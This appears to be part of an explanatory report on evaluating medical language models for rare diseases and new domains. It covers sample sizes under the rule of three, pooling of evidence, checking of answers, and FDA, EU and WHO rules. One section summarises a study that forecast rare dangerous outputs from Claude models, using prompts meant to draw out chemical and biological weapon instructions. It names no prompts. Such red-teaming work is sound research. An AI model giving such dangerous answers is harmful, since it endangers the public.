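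The sceptic can answer that an exam is better evidence about a person than about a model, because human skills come in familiar combinations and a model's may not. People can therefore easily overestimate a model, as Vafa and colleagues found. Doctors also practise for years under supervision, and they can refer a patient who puzzles them. The comparison with doctors is a good reason not to demand a test of every possible case, but it gives little reason to treat an exam result as enough. The FDA's paper likewise proposes adding tests in clinical settings and repeated checks after a device goes on sale.

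Test cases can be plentiful even where training data are scarce. Language models learn from little Amharic text, but an Ethiopian hospital sees Amharic-speaking patients every day. It could collect several hundred of their questions and have its doctors mark the model's answers. For microlithiasis, test cases are scarce too, because there are few patients.

Outsiders lack full access to the training text of nearly every leading model. Retrieval makes this matter less, because the model can work from a document that the user can also read. Even full access would leave a lot uncertain, since the models that Kandpal and colleagues tested still answered many questions wrong when the training text contained thousands of relevant documents.

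The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest when a model answers a question about a rare disease from memory and nobody can check the answer. A developer's average score does little to justify trusting the model in that case.

### Comparing a model with existing care

Even when a model is imperfect, the care available without it usually is too. Nguyen and colleagues cite an average delay of four to eight years in diagnosing rare diseases. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with such diseases, and its doctors would identify the disease in 15 of them within a year. A model names the right disease for 40. If each wrong suggestion leads only to a blood test, the model could help a great deal despite being wrong more often than right, but it could do more harm than good if wrong suggestions lead to lung surgery or doctors stop looking because of them.

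The result of such a comparison depends on who represents existing care. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. The agency also asks whether that clinician should be a generalist or a specialist. A model for a rural clinic might perform better than the only doctor available but much worse than a specialist in the capital. If a doctor will use the device, the relevant comparison may be the doctor's performance with and without it.

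Two sources of advice with the same average accuracy can carry different risks. If one doctor regularly mistakes microlithiasis for tuberculosis, a colleague may catch the error, but a model that does so may repeat it in every hospital that uses the model, and a second opinion from the same model won't help.

### Checking answers instead of predicting them

Users don't need to predict a model's errors if they can catch those errors before they do harm. Suppose a model names the right disease for 40 of 100 patients with genetic diseases. A genetic test then confirms 95% of the right diagnoses and wrongly confirms 1% of the wrong ones. On average, the test confirms 38 right diagnoses and 0.6 wrong ones, so about 98% of the confirmed diagnoses are right, although the model was right only 40% of the time.

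The result is much worse with a weaker check. If a doctor reads the suggestions, accepts all the right ones and spots only half of the wrong ones, they accept 40 right diagnoses and 30 wrong ones, so only 57% of the accepted diagnoses are right. People in Zhou and colleagues' survey often accepted wrong answers as right, so a human reader is not necessarily a good check.

Checking can replace prediction only under certain conditions:

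- The check catches most of the errors that occur in the new domain.
- It costs less than doing the work without the model.
- It happens before anyone acts on the answer.

Computer programs and mathematical proofs often meet all three, as the Brainfuck programs and the Jacobian counterexample did.

Checking a model's output is less often enough in medicine. A genetic test can reject a wrong diagnosis of microlithiasis, but nobody will order it if the model never suggests the disease. Most of the potentially severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, which a reader can't find by checking only what the answer includes. Innolitics reports that the FDA may treat a device as riskier if patients use it directly, because they can't check its output.

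Trusting a check also requires evidence that it catches errors. A second language model that reviews the first one's diagnoses may have learned from the same scarce text and make the same mistake.

### How many cases a test needs

Where nobody can check the answers in time, the evidence has to come from counting failures in advance. Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of the cases in its intended use, and a hospital tests it on *n* independent cases from that use. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

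(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than one in 20, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Cases tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
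|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,750 cases, and two raise it to about 6,300. A perfect record on 30 rare cases can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%.

A good model can easily miss this standard by chance. If its true failure rate is one in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it has a 37% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A hospital that wants to avoid rejecting good models needs a larger test that allows a few failures.

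The rarest diseases have too few patients worldwide to show that a model's error rate is very low. If a model correctly diagnosed 1,200 people with pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, roughly everyone on record, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would still be 0.25%. Most of those cases come from published papers, so the model may have seen them in training.

#### When 3,000 cases are worth fewer

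The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Rewording 300 cases ten times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent ones, because a model that fails on one version of a request is usually more likely to fail on the others. Patients from the same hospital also tend to resemble one another. Suppose a test includes 300 patients from each of ten hospitals, with a correlation of 0.05 between results at the same hospital. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + 299 × 0.05, or about 16. The 3,000 patients then provide about as much information as 188 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.6%.

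The bound also applies to all patients together, not to each group separately. If 1% of the hospital's patients speak Amharic, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 30 of them. The hospital could be confident that the model fails on fewer than one patient in 1,000 overall, while the model could still fail on nearly one Amharic speaker in ten.

### Borrowing evidence from related cases

Pooling a small sample with similar cases can lower the upper bound on a model's failure rate. Suppose a hospital has 30 cases of microlithiasis and 30 of each of nine other rare lung diseases, and the model gets all 300 right. If its failure rate is the same for all ten diseases, the upper bound is 1%. But if its results on the other nine aren't evidence of how it performs on microlithiasis, the bound for microlithiasis is still 9.5%.

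A compromise is to count each related case as a fraction of a case. If each counts as half, the 270 related cases add 135 to the 30, and the bound is 3/165, or 1.8%. The bound depends largely on the fraction chosen, and a test with no failures gives almost no evidence for choosing it. Statistical models can estimate how much failure rates vary from disease to disease, but only from data that include some failures.

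Accuracy can differ widely within medicine, which is a reason for caution in pooling results across diseases. Nguyen and colleagues report that the diagnostic agent DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 73% of cases in one public collection and 29% in another. Pooling is easier to defend when the cases share the features that make a model fail, such as few published descriptions or symptoms that suggest a more common disease. A hospital can partly test whether pooling is justified by leaving out one disease at a time and checking whether the results on the others predict the model's accuracy on the one left out.

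### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear even in a large test, but may still occur once millions of people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast them from a much smaller set of questions. The method relies on the randomness in a model's answers. A question that usually gets a safe answer might get a dangerous one once in 10,000 attempts. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular dangerous text.

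The forecast depends on the riskiest questions in the test. As the number of questions grows, the riskiest one tends to have a higher probability *p* of producing a dangerous answer, and each tenfold increase in questions multiplies −log *p* by roughly the same factor. Jones and colleagues estimated that factor from the ten riskiest test questions and extended the trend to larger numbers of questions.

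Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. With base-10 logarithms, −log *p* falls from 4 to 3, which is a factor of 0.75. If it keeps falling by that factor with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.69 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. A developer who saw no dangerous answers in a test of 1,000 questions could therefore still expect the riskiest of 100,000 questions to get one about one time in 50.

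Small risks also add up over many questions. If each of 10,000 questions has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one dangerous answer.

The researchers tested the method on several older Claude models, using questions meant to draw out instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions was too low 72% of the time. An error of a factor of ten is still large, since the true probability could be one in 100 when the forecast is one in 1,000.

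The method makes three main assumptions:

- Later questions come from the same source as the test questions.
- The riskiest test questions already follow the trend that governs much rarer ones.
- Someone, or some program, can recognise a failure when it occurs.

Jones and colleagues forecast results for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, and did not study changes in the kind of question. Their method therefore applies more to heavier use of a model than to use in a new domain. If a test contains no patients with microlithiasis, a trend fitted to questions about COPD would not reveal that the model always gets microlithiasis wrong. Jones and colleagues studied dangerous instructions and power-seeking choices, so it is unclear how well the method would forecast medical errors.

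### What an evaluation has to establish

An evaluation starts with the intended use, which should specify who will use the model, for which patients, in what language and with what information, and what they will do with the answer. The FDA's paper places each use on a grid according to how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In Innolitics' account, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not move it lower.

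The evaluation has to cover the whole system that people will use, including its search program and instructions. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's paper takes the same position. A hospital can't assume a product works just because the model inside it did well in someone else's test.

#### Choosing the cases

The test cases should include every important type of case in the intended use, with extra cases for rare diseases and small groups of patients. The evaluators then have to report results for each group, and weight each group by its share of patients when calculating an overall rate. Suppose a model fails on 2 of 100 common cases and 20 of 100 rare ones. A simple average gives a failure rate of 11%. If only 1% of the hospital's patients have rare diseases, the hospital's overall rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20%, or about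 2.2%. The evaluators still need to report the 20% rate separately, because neither average shows how often the model fails for patients with rare diseases.

The cases must also be new to the model. Private records created after its training ended are safest, because a developer can't easily prove that a published case was absent from the training text. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper mentions contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, along with questions that have become too easy and cases that don't represent real patients.

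#### Scoring the answers

A single accuracy figure gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed rash, so evaluators should specify which errors are severe before the test. They should also count excessive caution as an error. Under the FDA's proposals, a device that sends everyone to the emergency department does harm, and one that refuses reasonable questions also fails.

An evaluation should report figures for the cases a model declines to answer, as well as for its errors. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 cases, gets four of those wrong and passes the other 20 to a specialist. Its error rate on the cases it answers is 5%, which may be acceptable if a specialist is available. But if the 20 include every patient with a rare disease, the model doesn't help those patients, and the hospital may have bought it for them. The hospital could use the same figures to check whether an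 assessor or conformal prediction, if it uses either, picks out the right cases.

#### From records to patients

External validation comes next, and it should include more than one outside hospital, because results can vary as widely between hospitals as they did for the first Epic Sepsis Model. This evidence barely exists for rare diseases. None of the 15 studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed included a replication by an independent group.

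The FDA's paper describes five ways to confirm performance in clinical settings, listed by Innolitics in order of increasing rigour:

1. Evaluators run the system on past patients' records.
2. The system runs alongside normal care, but its answers stay hidden from the people providing it.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the system's answers in real cases.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, follows patients as they receive care.

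Running the model in the background is especially useful in a new domain because it tests the model on the hospital's real mix of patients without exposing them to its mistakes. It can't show how doctors would respond to the advice, and their response limited the benefit in both the American study and the Kenyan trial.

Only a prospective study can establish whether patients do better, and it may have to be very large. A trial would need roughly 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. That is more than twice as many as in the Kenya study. No such trial is possible for microlithiasis, so hospitals would have to rely on genetic tests and specialists to confirm each diagnosis.

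#### After an update

A model's clean record applies only to the version that produced it. When a developer changes the model, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same private cases and compare them answer by answer. Suppose the old version gets 270 of 300 cases right and the new one gets 276. That gain of six could come from fixing 18 old errors and making 12 new ones. If the new errors are all in patients with one disease, the hospital may prefer to wait before switching.

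A hospital can do this only if it knows that the model has changed. Many medical products send questions to a model that another company runs and can update at any time. In 2024, Innolitics suggested to the FDA that device makers repeat a fixed test every night to catch unannounced updates. A contract that keeps the same version until the hospital has tested the next one would give more protection.

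### What the rules ask for in late 2026

The FDA's discussion paper covers most of these requirements, but it is not binding. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and says it does not set expectations for evidence. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The discussion paper would require more evidence for riskier uses but does not specify how much, and it asks the public how to set sample sizes. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

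One question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the device and one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

The rule of three also limits what monitoring can reveal. Suppose clinicians review 500 answers a month, and an update doubles the rate of severe errors from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The chance of finding at least one error in a month rises only from 39% to 63%, so the hospital could easily miss the change. A hospital that sees one patient with microlithiasis in ten years would learn almost nothing from monitoring about how the model handles that disease. The first patients would also bear risks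 that an earlier study might have found.

Some rules on updates already exist. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final guidance that lets a manufacturer agree with the FDA on a plan for future changes, then make those changes without a new application each time. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application. One question in the discussion paper is what manufacturers should do when the supplier of the underlying model changes it.

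So far, these questions have hardly arisen in practice. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics describes one apparent exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to talk to patients, but a fixed protocol controls what happens. The general chatbots that people ask about their symptoms are outside the FDA's remit, so its proposals would not apply to a mother asking one about microlithiasis.

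#### Europe

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the main rule on accuracy in the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law. High-risk systems must be accurate to an "appropriate" level and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what measure. The Act sets no minimum accuracy or minimum number of test cases. Unless the standards still being prepared require more detail, a company could report one average figure for all patients, and a hospital would be unable to tell how well the system performs on rare diseases.

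AI-enabled medical devices can count as high-risk, but these duties won't apply to them until 2 August 2028, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Devices already on sale by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The Commission can also waive duties where medical device law gives equivalent protection. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate proposal, from December 2025, to move medical devices to another part of the Act. When the EU did the same for machinery, fewer of the Act's duties applied, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

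#### WHO and TRIPOD-LLM

WHO can advise governments but can't license devices. In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, it recommends independent audits after a model's release, with results published by characteristics such as age, race and disability. These audits would help reveal failures in small groups if they included enough people from each.

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist of what researchers should report, such as their data and prompts, when they publish studies of language models in medicine. It does not set a standard that a model must meet, so a study can follow the checklist perfectly and still find that a model is unsafe. The checklist is useful to hospitals because they can use a full report to judge whether the tested cases resemble their own.

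Researchers often leave out details a hospital would need to decide whether to trust a model. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to studies of kidney medicine and found that many omitted their prompts or gave incomplete information about their data. Few discussed bias or how people would use the model in practice. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a 2026 review of eight studies, found only one that cited TRIPOD-LLM. None of the eight published its prompts in full, so another hospital could not repeat the tests exactly on its own patients.
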